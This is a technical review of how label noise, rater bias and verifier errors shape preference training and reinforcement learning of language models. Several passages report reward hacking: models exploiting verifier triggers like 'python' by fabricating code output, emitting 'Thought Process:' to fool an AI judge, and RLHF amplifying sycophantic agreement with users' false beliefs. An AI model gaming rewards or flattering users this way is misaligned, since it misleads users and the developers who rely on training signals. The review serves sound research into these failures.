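Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, extended Feldman's theory to work out where memorizing noisy labels would do the most damage. Liu considers an item that appears l times among n training examples, each time with an independently noisy label. The item can also stand for l similar examples, such as l photographs of similar cats.

The importance weight of such an item is

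τ_l = E[α^(l+1)(1 − α)^(n−l)] / E[α^l(1 − α)^(n−l)],

where α is the item's unknown true frequency and E averages over the frequencies that items of this sort might have. The formula gives the frequency one should expect for an item after seeing it l times in n draws. Usually this is close to l/n.

Liu then supposes that the model memorizes all l labels and reproduces them in proportion. If a quarter of the item's labels are wrong, the model gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. The item's contribution to the excess error is its importance weight times the share of its labels that are wrong, and Liu proves that this is at least of order

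(l²/n²) × noise rate,

multiplied by a further factor for how much of the data consists of items of about that frequency. This is a lower bound. The actual cost is usually nearer (l/n) × noise rate, and for an item seen only once, Feldman's earlier result gives a cost of order 1/n.

The harm from noise rises with l whichever formula one uses. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, an item with 25 labels should come up about 25 times as often in use as an item with one. If the model errs on both at the noise rate, the common item causes about 25 times as many errors. Noise on frequent cases therefore raises average error more than noise on rare ones. Liu states this conclusion, which is the opposite of what people usually mean when they say that noise matters most in the tail.

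The case for worrying about rare prompts must rest on two other reasons. The first is that errors on them are hard to correct. When a prompt has 25 labels, a few mistakes stand out against the majority, but a single label has no others to be checked against. Liu finds that common methods for correcting noisy labels usually help on frequent items but have a substantial chance of making matters worse on rare ones. The second reason is the severity of the errors, which average error does not measure.

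### Majority votes and severity

A model that follows the majority of its labels behaves very differently from Liu's memorizing model. The table shows how often the majority is wrong when each label is independently wrong with probability ε.

| Independent labels | ε = 10% | ε = 25% | ε = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 15.6% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 10.4% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 4.9% | 26.7% |
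| 25 | 0.00002% | 0.34% | 15.4% |

The penalty strength β partly determines whether a trained language model acts more like a majority vote or like Liu's memorizer. In the earlier poison recipe example, where the noise rate is 25%, the ideal trained model gives the worse response 25% of the time at β = 1, 10% at β = 0.5, and about 0.002% at β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, the model therefore nearly always follows the majority.

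Weakening the penalty doesn't help a prompt with only one label. A reward model that fully memorizes that label keeps widening the gap between the two scores in favor of the response labeled better. At ε = 0.25, the label is wrong one time in four, and when it is wrong, the trained model gives the worse response almost every time.

An invented example shows how severe rare failures must be to outweigh common ones. Suppose developers collect 10,000 labels in proportion to how people use the model. One rare kind of prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 uses and has one label. The remaining uses fall into about 400 common kinds with 25 labels each. The noise rate is 25% everywhere, and the model follows the majority. A failure on a common prompt does one unit of harm, and a failure on the rare kind does S units. Per use, the expected harm is

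0.0001 × 0.25 × S from the rare kind, and

0.9999 × 0.00337 × 1 from all the others.

The single rare kind causes as much expected harm as all 400 common kinds together when S is about 135, and more when S is higher. A ratio of 135 isn't extreme if the common failures are clumsy summaries and the rare one is dangerous medical advice. All of this harm comes from noise, because with perfect labels the model in the example would never fail.

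The break-even point changes a great deal with the assumptions:

- With three labels on the rare kind instead of one, it rises to about 216.
- With a noise rate of 40% everywhere, it rises to about 3,800, because the common prompts now fail often too.
- With a noise rate of 10% everywhere, the rare kind causes about 60 times as much harm as all the others even if its failures are no worse than theirs.
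- If the model reproduces its labels in proportion, as Liu assumes, common and rare prompts fail equally often, and the break-even point is about 10,000.

When averaging cancels out much of the label noise on common prompts, rare prompts account for a larger share of the harm. A developer who hires more careful raters will reduce the total harm, but most of the remaining harm may come from prompts with very few labels.

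The example also assumes the same noise rate everywhere. Liu suggests that rare items may be mislabeled more often because people find them harder to recognize, and *CARE* (2026), which presents a method for learning from noisy data with rare classes, treats this as the more realistic case. It compared several sets of corrected labels with similar overall noise rates and found that accuracy improved less when more of the remaining errors were in rare classes. If the noise rate in the example is 40% for the rare kind and stays at 25% elsewhere, the break-even point falls from 135 to about 84.

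Severity also changes how the model should treat a lone label. Feldman's learner memorizes it because this minimizes the number of errors. Suppose a label favors complying with a request over refusing it, and has a 25% chance of being wrong. Following it leads to a harmful answer with probability 0.25, while ignoring it leads to an unnecessary refusal with probability 0.75. If a harmful answer is more than three times as bad as an unnecessary refusal, ignoring the label does less expected harm. The standard reward-model and DPO losses don't account for severity, so they give the same weight to a label that permits something dangerous as to one that forbids something harmless.

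### Do common prompts teach the model about rare ones?

The weakest assumption in all of these calculations is that each kind of prompt is a separate problem, with only its own labels as evidence. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) also assume independent subpopulations in their proofs in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, a follow-up to Feldman's work. They call this a significant simplification for natural language, but expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it. Feldman's theory allows for some connection between subpopulations, since an example needs memorizing only to the extent that the rest of the data can't predict its label.

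Defenders of the averaging view can reply that language models apply what they learn from common prompts to rare ones. A model pretrained on medical websites has probably already learned that St John's wort interacts with antidepressants, so the preference pairs only have to teach it to warn users about interactions, and pairs about other medicines can do that.

This reply succeeds when the learner's prediction from common prompts is more reliable than a rare prompt's label. Suppose common prompts let an ideal learner predict the right answer to a rare prompt with confidence q, and the rare prompt's only label contradicts that prediction. If the noise rate is ε, the learner should believe the label only if 1 − ε is greater than q. At a noise rate of 25%, it should ignore a lone contrary label whenever it is more than 75% sure. Noise on that label then does no harm, and the failure rate is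 1 − q. With q = 95%, the rare kind in the example fails 5% of the time instead of 25%, and the break-even severity rises from 135 to about 670. If the model learned enough from common prompts to fail on the rare kind no more often than on the others, the break-even severity would be about 10,000. Developers would then have little reason to worry about noise on rare prompts in particular, except where a failure would be catastrophic.

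Real models may give a single label too much weight, because they can fit it even when everything else they have learned contradicts it. Reward models do memorize to some extent. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that, for the vast majority of preference pairs, they classify the pair correctly more often after training on it.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, offer some evidence that models can transfer what they learn, although they studied much simpler systems than language models. They trained networks to add three handwritten digits, with 9 appearing least often. A network that processed each digit separately before combining them gave accurate sums for combinations it had never seen, while one that processed all three images together did much worse. When they also added characters that each appeared exactly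 once in training, the first kind of network could handle test examples that combined two of these characters, but only if it had memorized the training data. How well knowledge transfers therefore depends on how the model represents the problem, and memorization can support transfer.

Their theory also shows how errors from separate training examples can combine. In a linear model whose training labels have random noise of variance σ², the error due to noise shrinks for features that appear many times but stays at about σ² for a feature that appears once. An unfamiliar case that combines t such features can have an error of up to σ²t. A prompt about a patient with an unusual condition who takes an unusual drug could therefore combine mistakes from two training examples. This result is for numerical predictions, so it only suggests that preference training may carry a similar risk.

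Transfer can also fail because the rare prompt is an exception to the common pattern. When users ask for the maximum dose of a common painkiller, the better response usually states it clearly. The better response is very different if the user has just said that they no longer want to live. Thousands of ordinary pairs could make the model 95% confident in the wrong answer to that user. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) makes a related point about images, arguing that examples belong to the long tail because they differ from the common pattern, not only because they are rare.

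Noise is especially harmful for such exceptions, even when their own labels are correct. An ideal learner that assigns 95% probability to the common pattern needs strong evidence to abandon it, and noisy labels are weak evidence. If 1% of labels are wrong, one correct label is enough to make the learner favor the exception. At a noise rate of 10% it needs two agreeing labels, at 25% three, and at 40% eight. A rare exception may never receive that many. A network that memorizes more readily would need fewer, but it would also learn wrong labels more easily.

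The view is therefore most convincing for rare prompts whose right answer breaks a common pattern. If a model transfers well what it learns from common prompts, the labels on rare prompts that fit the pattern would matter much less, and developers could improve the model's answers to those prompts by collecting more data on common ones. This holds only if the labeling errors on common prompts are random, because the model would carry systematic errors over to the rare prompts too.

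## The view that consistent errors matter more than random ones

A model that generalizes from common prompts to rare ones can carry over mistakes too. Suppose raters tend to prefer responses that agree with the user over ones that correct them. A reward model trained on thousands of everyday pairs then learns to score agreement highly. The model trained with it may agree with a user who feels fine and plans to stop taking insulin, even if raters mislabeled no pairs about insulin.

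On this view, the damage from a labeling error depends mainly on whether the error recurs in a form a model can learn, and much less on whether the prompt is rare. Random errors cancel out where labels are plentiful, and where labels are scarce they affect only prompts similar to the mislabeled one. An error tied to a recognizable feature, such as agreement or a confident tone, can spread to any prompt where that feature could appear, however many labels developers collect.

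### More labels, same mistake

In the earlier example of a polished but false reassurance about two medicines, 70% of raters preferred the reassurance to the correct warning because of its style. In a Bradley-Terry model, a 70% preference corresponds to a score lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, for the reassurance. With 10 labels, the 95% margin of error on that lead is about ±1.4 points, so the warning could still score higher. The margin falls to ±0.43 with 100 labels and ±0.14 with 1,000. Extra labels make the estimate of the raters' preference more precise but don't correct their error.

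Training the language model then amplifies the preference. Suppose the starting model gives the reassurance 20% of the time and the warning 80%. By the formula for the ideal trained model, the reassurance rises to 37% at a penalty strength of β = 1, to 58% at β = 0.5 and to 99.9% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the model almost never gives the warning, even though nearly a third of the raters chose it.

Adding similar judges doesn't help much either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a panel of nine leading AI judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel was about as informative as two independent votes.

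### A verifier with built-in mistakes

Researchers can program a verifier to make a chosen mistake, which they can't easily do with human raters. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) did this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the right answer is always known. They trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using new problems at every step.

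On this view, an error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on anything else about the problem or the response. The rate of a random error stays fixed during training, but the rate of a systematic error can change because the model can learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers it.

The table shows how often each model solved new problems on the first attempt after training.

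| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | – |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
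| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Delay means that the model learns more slowly but approaches the accuracy it would have reached with a perfect verifier. OLMo was still 13.5 points behind at step 500 when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random. The models got around the formatting error by changing their formatting. In a more extreme run, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to reply in Chinese. However, wrongful rejections can do lasting damage if they cover a whole subject. A model that never earns a reward on one kind of problem can't learn from those problems, and if they are rare, the failure will barely lower its average score.

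In a plateau, accuracy improves and then levels off early. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every response by about step 50. GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same problem, and few differences were left.

In a collapse, the model unlearns the task. The models rewarded for "python" began writing text that looked like Python code and then making up its output. Those rewarded for "Certainly" put the word before mostly correct reasoning, so they still solved many problems.

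Collapse can begin when the verifier's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is very low. That rate depends on how often the model writes the trigger. Early in training, an ordinary response earns a reward about one time in five, while a response containing the trigger always earns one. Training therefore makes the trigger more common, which raises the false-positive rate. The kind of error also matters. In another test, Egashira and colleagues limited the near misses that the verifier accepted to only those above the correct answer or only those below it. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, probably because the one-sided errors pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

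A low rate does offer some protection. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. They recorded how often each phrase appeared before training and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average (its "conditional advantage"). Frequent phrases that went with poor answers caused collapse. With "Reason step by", which appeared in 12.8% of the initial responses, the trained model solved 2% of problems and mostly repeated its instructions. "Let me verify" went with similarly poor answers but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The model trained with that trigger stopped using the phrase and solved 89% of problems.

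One explanation is that a trigger has to become common in the model's responses before the model learns the task, because solving problems correctly soon earns nearly as much reward. This would fit the results when the verifier accepted "python" responses only some of the time. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but didn't fully collapse. When it accepted them 50% of the time, the models didn't exploit the trigger at all. A made-up answer that is rewarded half the time earns less than a real attempt once the model can solve more than half of the problems.

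The three outcomes also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model. Using a perfect verifier on one in ten steps mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it on half of the steps.

### Mistakes in a real test suite

Egashira and colleagues chose their errors by hand, while Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems. Each problem comes with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them. The tests accept the same wrong program every time it appears, so repeated training can't average the error away.

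Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the problems in two ways, with five runs of 400 steps each. In one arm, the model earned rewards by passing the original tests, and in the other, by passing a newer, stricter set with about 105 tests per problem. Everything else was the same. Zhang then scored both arms on 292 held-out problems, using the stricter kind of test. The arm trained with the stricter tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided beforehand that a gap below 1.5 points would count as small.

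During training, the original tests had given 8.37 points more reward than the stricter ones. Most of the extra reward went to 77 problems that Zhang had identified in advance. To find them, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and checked how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. On these 77 problems, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests and judged 48% of them wrong. Most of the rest had failed for other reasons, such as faults in the stricter tests.

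This result counts against the simplest version of the view. The errors were perfectly consistent but did little damage on average, probably because they had no common feature. The word "python" earned a reward on every sum, but a wrong program that passes one problem's tests is useless on the next problem. Zhang found no sign that the model was learning to exploit the weak tests. The share of undeserved rewards didn't grow, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. The share also didn't grow in two other small models over 800 steps, although only one of those experiments could have detected a modest increase.

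An error therefore has to involve something that the model can reproduce on many prompts, not just persist on one. The studies that Gupta and Joshi survey mostly fit this description. In one, an AI judge tended to accept responses that opened like a chain of reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

Zhang's small average gap doesn't rule out serious harm in a few places. Zhang's upper limit on the gap, 0.75 points, would still allow complete failure on two of the 292 problems. The same check flagged 47 of the held-out MBPP problems as having weak original tests. On those, the arm with better tests led by 1.60 points, compared with 0.03 on the other 81. A loss of that size on 47 problems lowers the overall average by only about a quarter of a point. But five problems accounted for 60% of the loss, and in a second model the difference went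 the other way, so this is weak evidence that the damage was concentrated on the weakly tested problems.

### From verifiers to human raters

Errors in preference labels also seem to matter more when they follow a feature the model can learn. *Learning Where It Matters* reports DPO experiments in which flipping 10% of labels according to response length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. The overall noise rate is a poor guide to the damage in both settings.

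The comparison is limited, partly because human biases are less reliable than a keyword rule, and Egashira and colleagues' models did not respond to a trigger that worked only half the time. A similar threshold applies when raters compare a correct response with a polished but false one. The false response gets the higher score only if polish fools more than half of them. Past that point, though, a reward model removes the raters' inconsistency. If polish fools 60% of them, the model scores the false response 0.41 points higher every time.

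The methods also differ in whether a model can discover new mistakes to exploit. Verifiers and reward models both score fresh responses during training, so the model can come across a trigger by chance and then use it more. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, which limits it to the errors already in them.

Egashira and colleagues found in experiments that wrongful rejections were much less harmful than wrongful acceptances. The two errors can't be separated in preference labels, because each wrong label rewards the worse response and penalizes the better one.

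### Do raters' errors lean one way?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human errors do not scatter evenly in every direction, which makes consistent mistakes more than a minor problem. In the PluriHarms dataset of harm ratings, which they use as evidence, less consistent annotators were more lenient, with a correlation of −0.65 between an annotator's inconsistency and average harm rating.

Random answering could produce some of this pattern. Someone who picks numbers at random on a 100-point scale averages about 50, which is lower than a careful rating of a clearly dangerous request. But random answers would affect the labels in much the same way, by making the most dangerous requests look milder than they are.

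Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, but the details suggest a smaller effect. They simulated panels of five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%. Panels drawn from the less consistent half differed on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure appears to come from adding the two counts together.

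Even 11% is a lot for safety labels, but these prompts have no known right answer, and the more consistent annotators could be consistently too strict. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Developers would have trouble choosing consistent annotators in advance, because neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted much of the inconsistency.

### Agreeing with the user

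The best-studied consistent error in preference data is a preference for sycophantic responses, which agree with the user's beliefs even when those beliefs are false. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and traced part of it to the labels, since raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. The error is common because people mention mistaken beliefs in all sorts of conversations.

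Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a bias reaches the trained model. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they pair every response that agrees with every response that corrects it, and take the log-odds that raters prefer the one that agrees. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters well, the reward is higher on average for agreement exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive. Light training against that reward then makes the model agree more often. The proof assumes unlimited labels, so collecting more of them can't remove the problem.

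Strong preferences count for more than mild ones in this average. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, and choose correction 99% of the time on the tenth. Agreement wins most of the comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are −0.09, so the reward favors correction. Raters who almost unanimously reject the worst responses can therefore offset a mild bias elsewhere.

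The effect of rater bias also depends on the starting model. With light training and a given reward gap, agreement increases in proportion to a(1 − a), where a is how often the model agreed before training. The increase is about 25 times as large at a = 50% as at a = 1%. A model is probably less sure of facts that seldom appear in its pretraining data, so the same rater bias could do more harm on obscure subjects than on familiar ones.

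To see how common such reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added mistaken suggestions to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made the model agree with the mistake more often on those questions and less often on the others. The increase was larger when there were more responses to pick from. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from raters, because a reward model that fails to identify the right answer could also score agreement higher.

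### A hotline number for the wrong country

Consistent errors can also occur on prompts that are both rare and dangerous. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes a case from OpenAI in which some annotators ranking responses to requests about self-harm favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. The paper gives this as an example of how annotators can fall back on their own biases when instructions are vague.

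An annotator who is thinking of American users will find a response with a phone number more helpful than one without, however many pairs they label. Scarce data therefore didn't cause this error, even though safety data labeled by humans made up only about 1% of the reward-model data in the main comparison, and conversations about self-harm were only part of that. Clearer instructions could prevent the mistake, as could annotators who think to ask where the user lives.

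The case is only an illustration. Mu and colleagues don't report how many annotators made this choice or whether a trained model later gave the number to people abroad.

### When rare cases are also the misunderstood ones

This view and the previous one can both be right, because raters may be most likely to share a misconception on rare, difficult prompts. Suppose a user asks what to put between the teeth of a friend who is having a seizure. The right answer is nothing, but many people believe something should go there, and raters who share that belief may prefer a response that suggests a folded cloth. Few training prompts cover this situation, the labels on them may be wrong for the same reason, and the advice could injure someone.

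Shapira and colleagues describe this mechanism as a possible source of sycophancy. In their account, raters favor responses that match their own beliefs, so they are more likely to prefer a response that repeats a misconception they share with the user. Shapira and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, but they haven't tested this.

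There is some evidence from AI verifiers that errors are concentrated in difficult cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. However, hard problems aren't necessarily rare, and human raters may behave differently.

The two views give opposite advice about collecting more labels. A majority vote corrects independent mistakes, as in the seizure example, but reinforces a shared misconception, as in the example of the two medicines. A developer can't tell these situations apart from the raters' level of agreement, because an answer given by 70% of them could be either correct or the misconception.

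## The view that missing examples and optimization pressure matter more than wrong labels

Someone who suspects that raters share a misconception can recheck the labels, but some failures come from replies that were never labeled. Suppose a user asks how to stay calm on a flight, and raters compare many pairs of replies about breathing exercises, music and arriving early. The starting model suggests taking a double dose of a relative's sedatives only once in 10,000 replies, so no rater sees that suggestion. Even if every label in the dataset is correct, the reward model may give the suggestion a high score when it comes up in training, and training will then make it more common.

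The argument's first claim is that training moves the model toward responses that the preference data barely cover, where the reward model's scores are least reliable. Its second claim is that the most serious failures may not appear in the data at all, so they have no labels to get wrong. If both are true, hiring raters who make fewer mistakes will do little to prevent those failures, and developers would do better to look for the missing examples or to optimize less hard.

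### Errors among the best-scoring responses

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model's errors do the most damage among high-scoring responses. The formula for the ideal trained model weights each response by a factor of exp(r/β), where r is the response's score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, this factor is about 150 times as large for a response that scores 1 as for one that scores 0.5. Errors among low-scoring responses hardly matter, because the trained model almost never gives those responses.

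To make this precise, they measure a response's true quality by its rank among the starting model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A function f turns true quality into the reward model's score. It may put responses in the wrong order, but it keeps the scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The trained model's average true quality is then

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)).

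This number is also the trained model's win rate against the starting model. How far training moves the model depends only on β, so any difference in win rate at a given β comes from the misranking.

Zhang and colleagues compared reward models that reverse the order of the best responses with ones that reverse the order of the worst. The table applies their formula to two reward models, one that reverses the best half of the responses and one that reverses the worst half. Both misrank 25% of randomly chosen pairs.

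| Penalty strength β | Correct ranking | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 75% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

When the best half is reversed, the win rate rises and then falls as the penalty weakens, which is over-optimization. Reversing the worst half makes little difference at any penalty strength. Zhang and colleagues also found that a reward model can misgrade most responses and still train a nearly ideal model, as long as it correctly ranks a small top share, such as the best 10%.

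The tail in this result is made up of responses, not prompts, so the result doesn't show that errors on rare prompts do more damage. The errors also don't have to be dangerous, since confusing an excellent answer with a great one counts.

The same formula does cover a more dangerous mistake, in which the reward model ranks the worst 0.1% of responses above all the others. The trained model would then give one of these responses about 1% of the time at β = 0.1 and 5% of the time at β = 0.02. At β = 0.1 the win rate falls only from 90% to 89%, so a developer who monitors average performance could miss a tenfold increase in the worst responses.

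Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment without deliberately wrong labels. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and a smaller model graded responses against it. The researchers then showed GPT-4.1 pairs of responses from other models and asked it to improve the rubric to distinguish between them. In one case, two responses had tied because both correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes. The new rubric gave credit for saying that the patient needed an urgent scan, which only one response did.

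They used these rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 health questions. "Good" pairs came from a weaker model and "great" pairs from a stronger one. The table gives the trained model's win rate against a stronger version of itself and its score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria curated by experts. The last two columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's choice between two responses on 1,000 training prompts, with ties counted as errors.

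| Pairs used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement on strong responses | Agreement on weak responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

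The second and third rows give the clearest support for the theory. Replacing a good pair with a great one improved agreement only on strong responses, and the trained model got better. The last row fits less well, because agreement on strong responses fell slightly while the win rate rose. Another limitation is that GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, although the HealthBench scores mostly moved in the same direction.

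Simply adding excellent responses to ordinary preference data didn't work as well. When Zhang and colleagues trained a standard reward model on pairs from the stronger model instead of pairs from the model they were training, the win rate fell from 26.8% to 22.4%. They suspect that the reward model learns superficial features of the stronger model's writing.

### A tiny average error and a dangerous response

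In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked when a learned reward function's low test error guarantees a good trained model. They measured the model's shortfall as regret, which here runs from 0 for the best possible behavior to 1 for the worst. They proved that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret.

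The required error depends on the response that appears least often in the data. Lukas Fluri's summary of the work gives a general bound, which for a single prompt reduces to

average error < (share of the rarest response × highest acceptable regret) / √2,

with the error measured as a fraction of the range of true rewards.

In the example of the nervous flyer, suppose safe advice makes up 99.99% of the starting model's replies and has a true reward of 1. The sedative suggestion makes up the other 0.01% and has a true reward of 0. The reward model scores safe advice correctly but gives the sedative suggestion a 2. Its average error is 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002, which would look excellent in testing. But to guarantee regret below one half, the average error would have to be below about 0.000035.

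With no penalty for leaving the starting model, the ideal trained model always suggests the sedatives. With a penalty of strength β, it suggests them 1.5% of the time at β = 0.2, 69% at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.05. If raters compare 1,000 pairs of replies to this prompt, there is an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 replies mentions the sedatives, and asking more raters to judge the same pairs would not change that.

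*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the model has only a 2% chance of producing the highest-scoring response before training. The reward still correlates with quality across the starting model's responses, so an ordinary test would suggest that the reward model works.

Adding data may not remove the problem if there are many ways to give a bad answer. Fluri's summary gives the example of a chatbot that could explain how to build a bomb in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. If developers accept an average error of 1% and there are 100 non-overlapping harmful styles, at least one style must make up 1% of the data or less. A reward model could get that style completely wrong and stay within the 1% limit. Fluri and colleagues also proved a version of the result for training with the usual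 penalty.

These are worst-case results. A dataset counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model would fit it, however unlikely training is to produce that reward model. In practice, a reward model that penalizes bomb recipes in twenty languages will probably also penalize a bomb recipe full of emoji. In a summary of the results, Fluri therefore treats them as only weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

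The model also has to produce the bad response before training can reinforce it. In the flight example, the model would write about 10,000 replies to that prompt, on average, before suggesting the sedatives once, and training might end first. The risk is probably greater when a model can reach the bad response in small steps that each earn a little more reward, for example by gradually becoming more reassuring.

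### When the penalty contains the error and when it doesn't

The usual penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the trained model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each response. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a reward model's score as true quality plus an error, and shows that whether this penalty can limit the effect of the errors depends on how common extreme errors are.

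An error is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. If a model gave responses with an error of 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behaved like the starting model, its average reward would rise by 10 points at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead gave responses with an error of 100,000 once in 10,000 times, it would get the same reward gain at a divergence of about 0.002. If large errors were exponentially rare, with probability e^(−t), either strategy would have a divergence of about 10.

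When errors are heavy-tailed, a model can therefore earn an enormous reward while staying close to the starting model and being no better on average. "Catastrophic" here refers to this lack of improvement, not to harm from the model's responses. But if the rare responses with extreme scores were also dangerous, the penalty would do little to prevent them.

Reassuringly, the result also shows that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors and true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit.

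Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light-tailed scores, though one test, on random text, was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score unusually highly. Using the best example 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.02 to 0.03 points, at a divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and future reward models could behave differently.

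Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the over-optimization that researchers have observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest instead that the reward model's error depends on a response's true quality. In their example, errors average zero at every level of quality, but they vary widely for middling responses and vanish for the rest. The highest scores then all go to middling responses that the reward model happens to overrate, so strong optimization never finds the best responses. Errors can mislead training in this way without consistently favoring any feature, as long as they vary more for some responses than for others.

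### Can a model exploit random label flips?

Random flips might seem too disorganized for a model to exploit. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyzed a simple case in which the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A response's expected quality above average is then a fixed fraction of its score above average:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

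If the noise has half the standard deviation of quality, 80% of any gain in score is a real gain in quality, however hard the model optimizes. Quality therefore rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall.

It is less clear whether random flips produce this kind of error. Raters may flip labels at random, but the trained reward model gives the same response the same mistaken score every time. A language model can learn to produce that response, much as the models in the earlier verifier experiments learned to write "python".

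In an early test, reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used it to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then trained much smaller reward models on these labels, either unchanged or with 25% of them flipped. Finally, they optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against the small reward models, either with reinforcement learning or by choosing the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses.

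Coste and colleagues found that with 25% wrong labels, reinforcement learning against a single reward model led to over-optimization unless they set the penalty weight to 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality. They also trained groups of five reward models and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus an amount based on how much the models disagreed. Both methods prevented over-optimization with a penalty weight of only 0.01.

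The most direct evidence about label noise comes from the simple average of the five reward models' scores. When Coste and colleagues used this average to choose the best of many responses, over-optimization appeared with noisy labels but not with clean ones. The reward models also disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy, and their disagreement grew about 2.5 times as reinforcement learning raised their average score.

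All five reward models had trained on the same wrong labels and differed only in their random starting values and data order. Since taking the lowest of their scores worked so well, the errors the language model exploited were probably quirks of individual reward models rather than mistakes all five had learned. Noisy labels seem to have made those quirks larger.

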